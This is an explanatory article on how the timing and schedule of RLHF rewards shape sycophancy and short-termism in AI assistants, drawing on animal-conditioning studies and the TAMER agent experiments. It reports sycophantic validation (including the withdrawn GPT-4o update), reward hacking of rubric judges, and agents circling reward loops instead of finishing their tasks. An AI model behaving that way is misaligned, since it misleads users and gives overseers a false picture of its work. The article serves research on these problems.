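# How the timing and schedule of reward shape sycophancy and short-termism in AI assistants

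## How is an assistant rewarded, and when does the reward come?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the first and longest stage of training, the developer trains the model to continue text from the internet. This produces a poor assistant, which may respond to a question about the capital of France with another question about the capital of Germany. Developers therefore add a second stage, called post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.

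Early chat assistants were rewarded mainly on people's opinions of single replies. A rater judges an answer right after reading it, usually long before anyone could know whether the advice was good. Training may therefore favour replies that please the reader over replies that are right, and it may ignore whatever happens after the reply. Both problems depend on what is scored, when it is scored, and how far back the credit goes.

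### From one reply to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that links states to actions) to collect more reward. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random and eventually learns a sensible rule.

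Nobody can write down such a formula for good advice, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from human judgements. The classic recipe has three steps and was published by OpenAI in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT. Developers first train the model on roughly 10,000 example answers, so that it answers questions instead of extending them. They then show people several replies to the same prompt, ask which are better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step. Finally, the assistant answers a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm uses the scores to adjust the assistant.

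The reward model gives every reply a score r. It estimates the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training lowers −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the comparisons, which pushes the scores of chosen replies above those of rejected ones. Adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

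Suppose now that a prompt in the last step reads, "I've disliked my job for a year. Should I quit?" The model writes four replies of about 300 tokens each, drawing every token at random from its current probabilities. The reward model gives 2.0 to reply A, which is warm and encouraging, 1.0 to reply B, which dwells on money, and 0.5 each to C and D. The one-point gap between A and B amounts to a prediction that raters would choose A 73% of the time. The average score is 1.0, so A has an advantage (its score minus the average) of +1, B of 0, and C and D of −0.5. The algorithm then changes the model's weights θ according to

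Δθ ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(reply | prompt),

where π is the probability that the model gives to that reply and ∇ marks the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise it. Reply A becomes more likely next time, C and D less likely, and B gives no push either way. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, then repeat the process over thousands of batches.

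The score is a prediction of which response a rater would pick. No user who is deciding whether to quit a job takes part in this process, and the rater, often a paid worker, does not bear the financial consequences of the advice.

### Where the episode ends

In general, reinforcement learning does take the future into account. The quantity it maximises is the return, the sum of the present reward and all later ones, each shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

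G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose advice pleases the user today, for a reward of +1, but causes them trouble six steps later, for a reward of −3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later reward keeps 53% of its weight and the return is about −0.6, so training discourages the advice. With γ = 0.5, the later reward keeps under 2% of its weight and the return is about +0.95, so training encourages the same advice. With γ = 0, the later reward has no weight and the return is +1.

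The sum runs to the end of the episode, the stretch of activity that training treats as one unit. In standard RLHF, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one reply. The developer draws the next prompt from a dataset, so the reply has no influence on it. The return then has a single term, G = r₀. It leaves out the user's next message, the resignation and the empty bank account in March, whatever the value of γ.

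Statisticians call a problem with one situation, one choice and one reward a contextual bandit. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) traces the approach to earlier machine-translation systems that learned from user feedback, and notes that reinforcement learning reduces to it when actions do not affect what comes next. That condition nearly holds for translation, because how a system translates one sentence seldom changes which sentence the user needs next. It clearly fails in a conversation about quitting a job, where each reply affects what the user asks next and perhaps what they do.

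Training is short-sighted between turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it, but not within a reply. The discount factor γ is in effect 0 between turns, so a reply gets no credit for what happens in later turns. Within a reply, the reward comes only after the last token, but implementations almost always set γ = 1 between tokens, so the opening words lose no credit for coming early. Training can therefore reinforce a dull opening paragraph if it makes the fourth paragraph excellent.

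Including long conversations in the training data does not by itself make the reward for a reply depend on what happens later in the conversation. According to Lambert, developers normally collect a preference only on the final reply. Where raters judge every reply, developers commonly split the conversation into separate prompts, with the earlier turns as fixed context. The model may well be trained on its reply at turn eight, but the quality of that reply does not affect the reward for turn seven.

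Slower feedback also comes after release. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes how developers retrain reward models on data from people using the released assistant, as OpenAI did to make ChatGPT less evasive and wordy. This data could reflect some later consequences of advice, because a user whose plan has failed may come back and rate a reply poorly. But the rating applies to the reply on the screen at that moment, while the harmful advice may have come months earlier.

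### Four meanings of "delay"

"Delayed" or "long-term" rewards can mean different things in proposals to fix these problems. The user above, for example, gets a reply in March, resigns in April, and knows by November how the resignation turned out.

In a hindsight rating, the user could rate the March reply in November instead of March. The episode stays the same length, with one reply and one score, but the user now bases the score on what happened afterwards, such as months without income or a better job. The score also reflects luck, since sound advice sometimes ends badly.

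How far ahead a rater is asked to look is a separate choice from when the rating is collected. A rater can read the reply in March and be asked, "Will this person be glad of this advice in a year?" That judgement is immediate and covers a year, but it rests on a forecast. Conversely, a rater could be asked in November only whether the reply was pleasant to read, in which case the eight-month wait would add nothing.

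The horizon is the number of turns over which training adds up rewards. If the assistant's first reply is a question about savings, it might score poorly on its own because the user wanted an answer, but lead to a high total reward over ten turns. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) models a conversation as H turns with one reward for the whole, and values each reply by the reward expected once the conversation is complete. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) also treats each reply as one action in a sequence of H steps, with the conversation so far as the state. But a ten-turn conversation can take less than fifteen minutes, so lengthening the horizon from one turn to ten takes in the rest of the March conversation but nothing that happens in November.

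Rewards also vary in how often they come. Psychologists call this the reinforcement schedule and have studied it in animals, along with delay, for most of a century. Ten replies about the job could earn ten scores, a single score at the end, or just two scores, one each time the user clicks a thumbs-up. The total may be the same in each case, but with a single score it is much harder to work out which reply deserved it, a difficulty known as credit assignment.

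| What changes | Ordinary per-turn rating | Changed version for the job question |
|---|---|---|
| When the judgement is made | March, on reading the reply | November, once the result is known |
| How far ahead it looks | Often just the reply's quality | The user's position a year on |
| Turns over which rewards add up | One | All ten turns of the conversation |
| How often rewards come | After each reply | Once, at the end |

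Any of these can change while the others stay put, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the rest.

### Sycophancy and short-termism

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reviews a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days, lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions" alongside flattery. In a 2026 study of personal guidance conversations, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used a classifier that checked for willingness to push back, to hold a position under challenge, and to praise work only as much as it deserves. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted on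 the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

Short-termism is behaviour that helps in the current turn but harms the later conversation or the user's life. It can overlap with sycophancy, as when an assistant says "Yes, quit, you deserve better", but either can occur without the other. If a user left a job years ago and wants to hear that the old boss was a fool, an assistant that agrees against the evidence is sycophantic, though its answer may have no later consequences. If the user instead asks for a resignation letter, and the assistant writes a good one without asking about the contract, the assistant is being short-termist without flattering the user, who may lose a bonus due a fortnight later. The difference matters for measurement because a careful reader can often spot sycophancy in a transcript, but the transcript won't show the lost bonus.

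Sycophancy and short-termism describe behaviour, not training methods. Training is myopic, or short-sighted, when it credits each reply only with its own immediate reward. Such training can still produce far-sighted behaviour. If raters like replies that mention six months' savings, the model will learn to mention them, because the raters have already considered the future. Conversely, a developer could add up rewards over fifty turns but reward only the user's good mood, and end up with an assistant that serves the user badly. The training set-up determines which consequences can affect the reward, but researchers have to test how the assistant then behaves.

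### What supplies the reward now

Human ratings are no longer almost the only source of reward. For mathematics and code, developers now rely on verifiable rewards, where a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. This rewards the outcome and takes seconds, but no such test exists for advice on whether to leave a job. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), these checks are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check, whereas reward models built on preferences work almost anywhere but can be opaque.

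For open-ended requests, many developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for a particular prompt. A language model judges the response on each criterion, and the results are combined into one score. A rubric for the job question might give credit for asking about savings and deduct points for endorsing the plan with little information. One template that Lambert reproduces, for science questions, calls for 7 to 20 items, with weights from 1 to 5 and negative weights for common mistakes. The model being trained can fool this judge, which is a form of reward hacking, or raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the judge used in training with a stronger panel of judges and counts the criteria on which the training judge gives credit but the panel does not.

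Training practice has changed quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, finished training its 2025 R1 model with a round of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with preference reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company has dropped conventional reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, it now uses rubrics, and the network that writes the answers also grades them, with only a small set of human annotations. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as well, and GLM-5's criteria include consistency over long dialogues. The survey adds that companies often document these practices only partly.

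People's on-the-spot choices still shape the reward, however. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric writer and the judge on pairs of replies with a recorded preference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) rewards a rubric writer when its rubric ranks the report that human annotators preferred above the one they rejected. In both, the comparisons train models that help produce the assistant's reward, rather than training the assistant directly. The GPT-4o update did add a reward based directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to OpenAI statements quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though one human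 comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent. Those laboratories do not publish their full training recipes, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the reward comes from human preference data.

Whether the judge is a person or an AI, and whether or not it uses a rubric, it usually scores a single reply as soon as the reply is finished. Training for agents, which search the web or run code before they answer, gives one reward after a long chain of actions, but even forty searches and an answer are still a single turn in the conversation. Judgements of single replies probably still matter most for personal advice, because no program can check it.

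## What do delay and schedule do to learning in animals and people?

Much of what psychologists know about late and irregular rewards comes from studying operant conditioning, in which an animal's voluntary behaviour changes according to its consequences. A rat that gets a food pellet for pressing a lever presses it more often, which psychologists call reinforcement. Experimenters can delay the pellet or give one for only some presses, much as a developer can delay the rewards for an assistant's replies or reward only some of them.

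### How delay slows learning

Some early experiments suggested that delaying a reward made no difference to learning. *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient* (Perin, 1943) describes one by John Watson, in which rats learned to dig through sawdust for food equally well whether they ate at once or had to wait. But the delayed rats waited beside the food dish, which may itself have rewarded the digging immediately. Other experiments had given very different results, and Perin set out to measure how learning changes with the length of the delay.

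In 1948 G. Robert Grice tried to remove every cue that might connect a rat's choice to its delayed reward. His rats chose between a black alley and a white one. Whichever they chose, they then waited in a grey compartment and entered a grey box, which held food only if they had chosen correctly. Even half a second of delay slowed learning. With a five-second delay the rats needed hundreds of trials, and with ten seconds most had still not learned after more than a thousand. Rats with a five-second delay learned much faster if the final box matched the colour of the alley they had chosen.

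Rats cope with longer delays when they can press a lever whenever they like. Cardinal and Cheung (2005), in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, gave rats one lever that did nothing and another that delivered a food pellet after 0, 10 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. Every group came to prefer the working lever, but the delayed groups learned more slowly and never pressed as much as the group that got food immediately. According to earlier work they cite, normal rats can learn with delays of up to 32 seconds, or 64 if they already know the test chamber.

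When a delayed pellet arrives, a rat may connect it with the press that earned it, with something it did in the meantime, or with being in the chamber. Earlier time in the chamber without food may help because it gives the rat less reason to credit the place. The same problem could explain why, in a second batch of rats, delay reduced pressing on the working lever but increased it on the useless one. The brain seems to have some specialised means of avoiding these failures of credit assignment. Rats with damage to the nucleus accumbens core, a small region deep in the forebrain, learned normally when food was immediate but fell behind healthy rats when it was delayed by 10 seconds, and further behind at 20.

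A few kinds of learning survive much longer gaps. A rat that falls ill hours after tasting something new will avoid that taste. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, argued that delay weakens this aversion because the rat learns during the wait that the taste is safe, not because its memory of the taste fades. Rats that drank a solution twice before a single poisoning learned less aversion than rats that had only the second drink. A fading memory cannot explain this, since both groups had their last drink equally recently.

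### Signals that fill the gap

Psychologists have usually explained learning from delayed rewards by a chain of events between the act and the reward, as Barnes notes in a thesis that cites Grice among others. For example, a sound that regularly precedes food can become rewarding in itself, and is then called a conditioned reinforcer.

Williams (1991), in *Marking and bridging versus conditioned reinforcement*, tested whether the sound works for this reason or just by drawing attention to the choice. Four rats chose between two levers, with a light or a noise indicating which was correct, and food followed a correct choice after 3, 6 or 12 seconds. Once a rat had made ten correct choices in a row, Williams reversed the rule and counted how many trials it took to learn the new one. A tone that filled the delay after correct choices cut the number of trials by about 70%, and a brief tone just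 after a correct choice cut it by about 60%. When the same tones followed every choice, right or wrong, the rats learned no faster than with no tone.

The experiment was small, and one rat died before the end. The longer delays also came later in training, when the rats had more practice, so the experiment is a poor guide to the effect of delay itself. The ranking of the tones was consistent, though, and the helpful tones were those that distinguished good choices from bad ones.

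Other experiments have found some benefit from signals that carry no such information. *Marking in a Visual Operant Discrimination in Pigeons* (Edgar, 1984) describes work by David Lieberman and colleagues in which an experimenter picked up each rat just after it chose an arm of a maze, whether or not the choice was correct. The rats learned despite a 60-second delay. In a later test with a two-minute delay, rats learned if a two-second light or burst of noise followed the choice, but not without such an event. The researchers proposed that a surprising event marks the preceding act in memory, so that the animal recalls it when food arrives. Delaying the marker by 30 seconds significantly slowed learning. Edgar then looked for the effect in pigeons and did not find it in eight experiments. It appeared clearly in three more, after a change of procedure left the birds with no indication of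 when a trial began, so marking seems to be real but sensitive to the procedure.

Signals also help sustain behaviour that an animal has already learned. *Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement* (2026) rewarded pairs of subjects for coordinating their responses, then made the reward later and later. Most pairs kept coordinating for longer when a signal accompanied the delay. The effect of a signal is less simple in people. *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance* describes a task in which an outcome followed a person's action after two or six seconds, sometimes with a half-second signal in between. The signal could compete with the action or strengthen its link with the outcome, depending on how soon the outcome followed the action.

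### Rewarding only some responses

In 1957 Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner published *Schedules of Reinforcement*, a large collection of records of how animals, mostly pigeons, respond under different rules for earning food. On a ratio schedule, the animal gets food after making a certain number of responses. On an interval schedule, it gets food for the first response after a certain amount of time. The required number or time can be fixed or can vary around an average.

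| Schedule | Example of the rule | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every 50th peck earns food | A pause after eating, then a fast run of pecks |
| Variable ratio | On average one peck in 50 earns food | Fast and steady pecking |
| Fixed interval | The first peck after 60 seconds earns food | Few pecks at first, more as the minute runs out |
| Variable interval | The first peck after an unpredictable wait, on average 60 seconds, earns food | Slower but steady pecking |

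Given two options at once, animals divide their effort in a regular way. Richard Herrnstein let pigeons peck at two keys with different variable-interval schedules, and in 1961 reported what became known as the matching law:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses on each key and R₁ and R₂ the rewards they earn. If the left key yields 30 rewards an hour and the right key 10, the bird makes about 75% of its pecks on the left. The size of the reward matters too. When Cardinal and Cheung made one lever pay four pellets and the other one pellet, at the same average interval, their rats shifted towards the larger payment.

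Behaviour that no longer earns a reward dies away, which psychologists call extinction, but it usually dies away more slowly if it was rewarded only some of the time. In 1939, Lloyd Humphreys trained students to blink at a light by following it with a puff of air to the eye. Students who got the puff on a random half of the trials kept blinking for longer after the puffs ended than those who got it every time.

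One explanation is that irregular rewards make it harder to notice when rewards have stopped. If every response has earned food, a single failure is new to the animal. But if each response had a one-in-ten chance of earning food, 20 responses in a row would fail 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) even if nothing had changed. Other explanations are that the animal learns to keep going through frustration, or that its memory of recent failures becomes a cue to try again.

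However, persistence is different from strength, because an animal on a partial schedule may respond less during training and still keep responding longer after reward ends. When something else disrupts the behaviour, such as free food before a session, behaviour that has earned more reward often declines less.

### Does the spacing of rewards set the speed of learning?

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that, across a wide range, the number of times a cue was paired with a reward did not affect how much mice learned over a fixed period, contrary to the usual assumption that more pairings mean more learning. The mice heard a quarter-second tone and got a drop of sugar water about a second later, and they showed that they had learned the connection by licking before the water came. They needed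 94 trials on average when trials were a minute apart, but only 8.8 when trials were ten minutes apart. Both groups therefore took about an hour and a half to learn, although the second group received about a tenth as many rewards.

In groups with gaps of 30 seconds and five minutes between rewards, mice learned from each reward in proportion to the time since the last one. The same rule held for electric shocks. It failed at a gap of one hour, where it predicted learning in 1.3 trials but the mice took 3.6.

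Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for the advantage of long gaps between trials. Mice given six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as mice given fifty, so the advantage did not come from fewer rewards in a day. Keeping those mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes made no significant difference. Unrewarded tones during the long gaps did not remove the advantage, and extra drops of chocolate milk reduced it only slightly.

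The experiment also lengthened the gap between rewards without changing the gap between tones. The tones still came a minute apart, but only half led to sugar water, so the average gap between rewards doubled. The mice that learned needed 45 rewards, about half the usual number, and so heard roughly the usual number of tones. By the end, though, they licked less than half as often as mice rewarded after every tone, and two of the ten mice never showed the learned response. When each tone had a one-in-ten chance of reward, a dopamine response to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the four needed by mice rewarded every ten minutes.

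To explain this, Burke and colleagues propose that the brain learns backwards from rewards. Each time a reward arrives, the brain updates an estimate of how often the cue comes before a reward, then converts this into an estimate of how often a reward follows the cue:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue).

Both parts must use the same stretch of past experience. If rewards are rare, the first part gets few updates, so each update has to count for more. The researchers compared this model with temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that neuroscientists have long used to explain dopamine. It adjusts its predictions at every moment according to how wrong they were. The standard version did not reproduce the results. A version with its learning rate adjusted to the gap between rewards came closer, but it still needed more training time when trials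 were further apart.

This is strong evidence about how mice learn that a tone predicts sugar water. However, the mice did not have to do anything to earn the sugar water, and the delay between tone and reward never changed. The findings therefore concern how often rewards come and do not affect Grice's results on delay.

### Why a near reward can beat a larger one

Delay also affects choices between rewards that an animal already understands. In experiments published in 1987, James Mazur offered pigeons a small amount of food after a fixed delay or a larger amount after a delay that he adjusted. He lengthened the second delay when a bird chose the larger amount and shortened it when it chose the smaller, until the bird picked each about equally often. The results fitted a simple formula:

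V = A / (1 + kD),

where V is the present value of a reward, A its size, D the delay, and k a number that expresses how impatient the individual is.

Suppose a person has k = 0.1 per day and can have 50 now or 80 in ten days. The 80 is worth 80/(1 + 1) = 40 to them today, so they take the 50. If both rewards are delayed by another thirty days, the smaller is worth 50/(1 + 3) = 12.5 and the larger 80/(1 + 4) = 16, so the person prefers to wait for the 80. If nothing commits them to that choice, they will change their mind as the smaller reward gets close.

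The discount factor γ used in reinforcement learning never produces such a reversal. It multiplies value by the same fraction for each step of delay, which makes the discounting exponential. With γ = 0.95 per day, the 80 in ten days is worth 47.9, slightly less than the 50. Adding thirty days to both delays shrinks the values by the same proportion, to 10.3 and 10.7, so the smaller reward is still worth more.

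*Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (Ainslie and Herrnstein, 1981) tested six pigeons for preference reversal. Each trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so choosing the small reward did not bring the next trial any sooner. The birds favoured the smaller, earlier food when the wait for it was short and switched to the larger, later food when the waits for both were longer. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that found the same pattern in people on a wide range of tasks.

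Hyperbolic discounting can be a reasonable response to an unknown risk of losing a promised reward. If the risk were known and constant, exponential discounting would be correct. If the risk is unknown, a reward that is still on offer after a long wait was probably a safe one, so each further day should reduce its value by less. Moore and colleagues give the mathematics, which comes from earlier work by Peter Sozou. When the possible risks λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average of e^(−λt) over them is exactly 1/(1 + kt).

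Reinforcement learning uses exponential discounting mainly for convenience. It lets an algorithm calculate the value of a situation from the value of the next one, a shortcut that fails with the hyperbolic formula. Moore and colleagues simulated people and an app that decides when to nudge them towards a distant goal, such as finishing physiotherapy. When the app also had to learn how a person's surroundings worked, it did better with a well-chosen exponential approximation than with the person's true hyperbolic formula.

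### What carries over to a language model

Unlike a pigeon's impatience, an assistant's discount factor is a number its developer chooses. If the developer sets γ = 1 across a ten-turn conversation, a reward at turn ten counts in full at turn one. Stored rewards don't fade either. A computer can keep the exact text of the March advice about quitting a job and use a November rating to make that text more or less likely, although the model may have changed in the meantime. There is therefore no fixed delay, in seconds or months, that would keep a model from learning as ten seconds kept most of Grice's rats from learning.

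The findings on spacing do not transfer directly either, because the developer also sets the size of each adjustment to the model. A hundred ratings have the same effect on a given model whether people supplied them in an hour or over a year. A developer could give rare rewards more weight, as the mouse brain apparently does, but ordinary training does not do this automatically.

The difficulty of linking an act with its outcome does carry over to models, though for them the number of possible causes matters more than the length of the wait. Each pellet the rat receives has several possible causes. Likewise, if the user who quit their job is happier in November, the cause may be any of ten replies, a friend's advice, or an unexpectedly good job market. Even a perfect record of the conversation would not show which it was.

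Williams's tone resembles a per-turn rating, since both come immediately and separate good choices from bad. That advantage helps to explain why developers rely on such ratings. But the tone followed only the choices that led to food, whereas raters approve of advice when nobody has checked that it will turn out well. If the tone had often followed the wrong lever, it would presumably have drawn the rats towards that lever. A conditioned reinforcer also tends to lose its power once food stops following it, while the reward model's score keeps its full force until a developer retrains or replaces the model.

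Human impatience can enter training through the ratings, whatever discount factor the developer chooses. Suppose a reply that endorses quitting would give a user 50 units of comfort today, while one that urges caution would give 80 units of benefit in ten days. With k = 0.1, the user rates the comforting reply higher. The same user would choose the cautious advice if asked a month earlier. If this holds for advice as it does for food and money, people should be more far-sighted when they write criteria in advance than when they react to a reply they have just read.

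The comparison with reinforcement schedules is weaker. A reward model that scores every reply in training resembles continuous reinforcement, and thumbs-up clicks from a few users resemble an intermittent schedule. But a rat can learn from a missing pellet, whereas a reply that nobody rates usually has no effect on training, so the resemblance gives little reason to expect that clicks would make sycophancy especially persistent. And where developers use the clicks to train a reward model, that model then scores every reply, which makes the schedule continuous.

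Extinction also works differently. Under the simple rule in the previous section, if every reply to a prompt scores zero, none has an advantage and the reward changes nothing. The assistant would keep flattering users regardless of how often flattery had been rewarded before, although the penalty for drifting might pull it back towards the starting model. To unlearn flattery, it has to produce a candid reply that scores higher than the flattering ones.

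Continuous reward might then make the habit harder to remove, the opposite of the usual result in animals. Suppose continuous reward has raised the share of flattering replies to 99%, while occasional reward has raised it only to 80% over the same number of updates. The chance that a batch of four replies includes at least one candid reply for the algorithm to reinforce is about 4% after continuous reward and 59% after occasional reward. These figures come from a simplified training rule, and real systems include other adjustments that could change the result.

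No published experiment appears to test directly whether the reward schedule affects how quickly a model unlearns flattery. A researcher could train two copies of a model to flatter, rewarding one every time and the other at random, then reward candour in both and count the updates each needs to stop flattering. The copies would have to be equally sycophantic at the start of the second stage, because otherwise a difference in the counts could reflect how strong the habit had become rather than how persistent it is.

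## What happened when agents learned from rewards people gave as they watched?

Before chat assistants existed, several research groups had people train software agents by watching them act and pressing one key to reward them or another to punish them. Some of these experiments varied the agent's discount factor, so they are an unusually direct test of what happens when a learner adds up human approval over a longer future.

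### Teaching with two keys

In 2008, the computer scientists Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a system in which an agent learns from rewards a person gives while watching it. Knox and Stone (2014) explain in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that TAMER first corrects for the person's reaction time. Someone who presses a key to give a reward is usually responding to something the agent did a moment earlier, so TAMER divides the credit among recent actions according to how likely each was to be the target.

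In one version, the target lies between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds before the press. If the trainer presses the key 0.3 seconds after the agent starts a new action, 40% of that window falls in the previous action and 60% in the new one, and TAMER splits the credit accordingly. It then trains a model to predict how much reward the person would give for any action in any situation. The agent simply takes the action with the highest predicted reward:

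a = argmax R̂(s, a),

where s is the situation, a the action and R̂ the prediction. The agent ignores where the action leads, so its discount factor γ is 0, as it is between turns in standard RLHF.

Other groups had also made their agents short-sighted. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone found that earlier projects had mostly used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, lower than is usual in reinforcement learning. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept 13% of its weight. Knox and Stone were the first to point out this pattern, and they wanted to know whether there was a good reason for it.

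### Why generous rewards can keep an agent from finishing

They suspected the reason was people's generosity with rewards. In an experiment by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone found the same in 45 of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave more reward than punishment.

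Generous rewards cause trouble when reaching the goal ends the episode, because the rewards then stop. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step on a five-step route to the goal, or 0.5 per step for as long as it circles a loop elsewhere. With a discount factor of γ, the route is worth (1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ) and the loop is worth 0.5/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Value of the route | Value of the loop | Better choice for the agent |
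|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Route |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 1 | Route |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 5 | Loop |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 50 | Loop |
| 1 | 5 | Infinite | Loop |

The loop becomes the better choice once γ passes about 0.87. The trainer could try to offset the loop's reward with a bonus at the goal, but the bonus would have to be about 47 at γ = 0.99, and no finite bonus would be enough at γ = 1. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

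Knox and Stone first looked for it in mountain car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. They took 19 reward models, each learned from a different person who had trained a TAMER agent, and had new agents learn from each model at 15 discount factors (γ) between 0 and 1. After 4,000 attempts, the agents did as badly as possible with all 19 models at γ = 1 and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Yet with every model, the agent at γ = 1 collected more predicted human reward per attempt than the one at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents and saw all of them going in circles.

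But the 19 people had trained short-sighted agents, and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. So in the next experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The agent was a simulated robot looking for water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

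For this experiment Knox and Stone built an agent that they later named VI-TAMER. It learns the same model of human reward as TAMER but plans ahead, using a method called value iteration. It repeatedly updates the value V of each cell according to

V(s) ← max over a of [R̂(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the cell that action a leads to. The agent updated every cell about 40 times per move, which kept its behaviour close to the best possible for its current reward model. Any failures would therefore come from what the agent was trying to maximise and not from poor planning.

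The group sizes and significance tests imply that the robot reached the water all five times for all ten trainers at γ = 0, seven of eight at 0.7, five of ten at 0.9 and one of seven at 1. The groups are small, and the results at 0 and 0.7 do not differ significantly, but a gap as large as the one between 0 and 1 would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0006).

After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. Trainers tried to adapt. At γ = 0, all ten gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment than reward. One trainer at 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. But half of the trainers who mostly punished still left a loop with a positive total in the maze.

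### Letting the task continue

In their 2013 paper *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone then changed the task so that the robot returned to the start when it reached the water and kept collecting rewards. In reinforcement learning, such a task is called continuing, while a task that ends at the goal is called episodic. In the example above, an agent that can repeat the route forever at γ = 0.99 values it at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, twice as much as the loop. Generosity does less damage here because it raises the value of every option equally when none of them stops the rewards.

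This time 107 people trained the robot. It reached the water all five times for 14 of 20 trainers at a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, 19 of 23 at 0.99 and 12 of 23 at 1. A discount factor of 1 works badly for an endless task because any steady stream of positive rewards adds up to infinity. Results did not differ significantly among the lower discount factors, so looking ahead no longer hurt the robot's performance.

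Far-sighted learning also had some benefits. Of the 19 successful agents at γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the water from all ten test cells off the usual route. When the researchers blocked that route, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of the 14 successful agents at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The far-sighted agents seem to have learned where the goal was as well as which moves their trainers liked, though they may also have visited more of the test cells during training.

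The 2014 article combines these studies with three more, and the later results are less encouraging. VI-TAMER can update every cell only because the maze is tiny. Most practical algorithms focus on situations close to the current one, so Knox and Stone tested an agent that planned this way, with γ = 0.99 and a continuing task. It took a median of 250 moves to first reach the water, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. The agent initially valued every cell at zero, so generous rewards made familiar cells look better than ones it had never visited. With this planner, 19 people training on the continuing task did about as well as 18 on the episodic one.

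Knox and Stone also repeated the mountain car experiment as a continuing task, using the same 19 reward models. The car did better than in the episodic version at every discount factor (γ) of 0.3 or higher, but its performance still fell as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

In the last experiment, 59 people trained the robot at γ = 0.99 in a maze with a pit closer to the start than the water. VI-TAMER again did far better when the task was continuing than when it was episodic. In the episodic version, the agent with the weaker planner succeeded more often than VI-TAMER, probably because it was worse at finding loops that collected reward. Better optimisation made results worse here because the agent had the wrong objective. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for applications at the time, and continuing tasks for research into far-sighted learning.

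### Praise as a comment on progress

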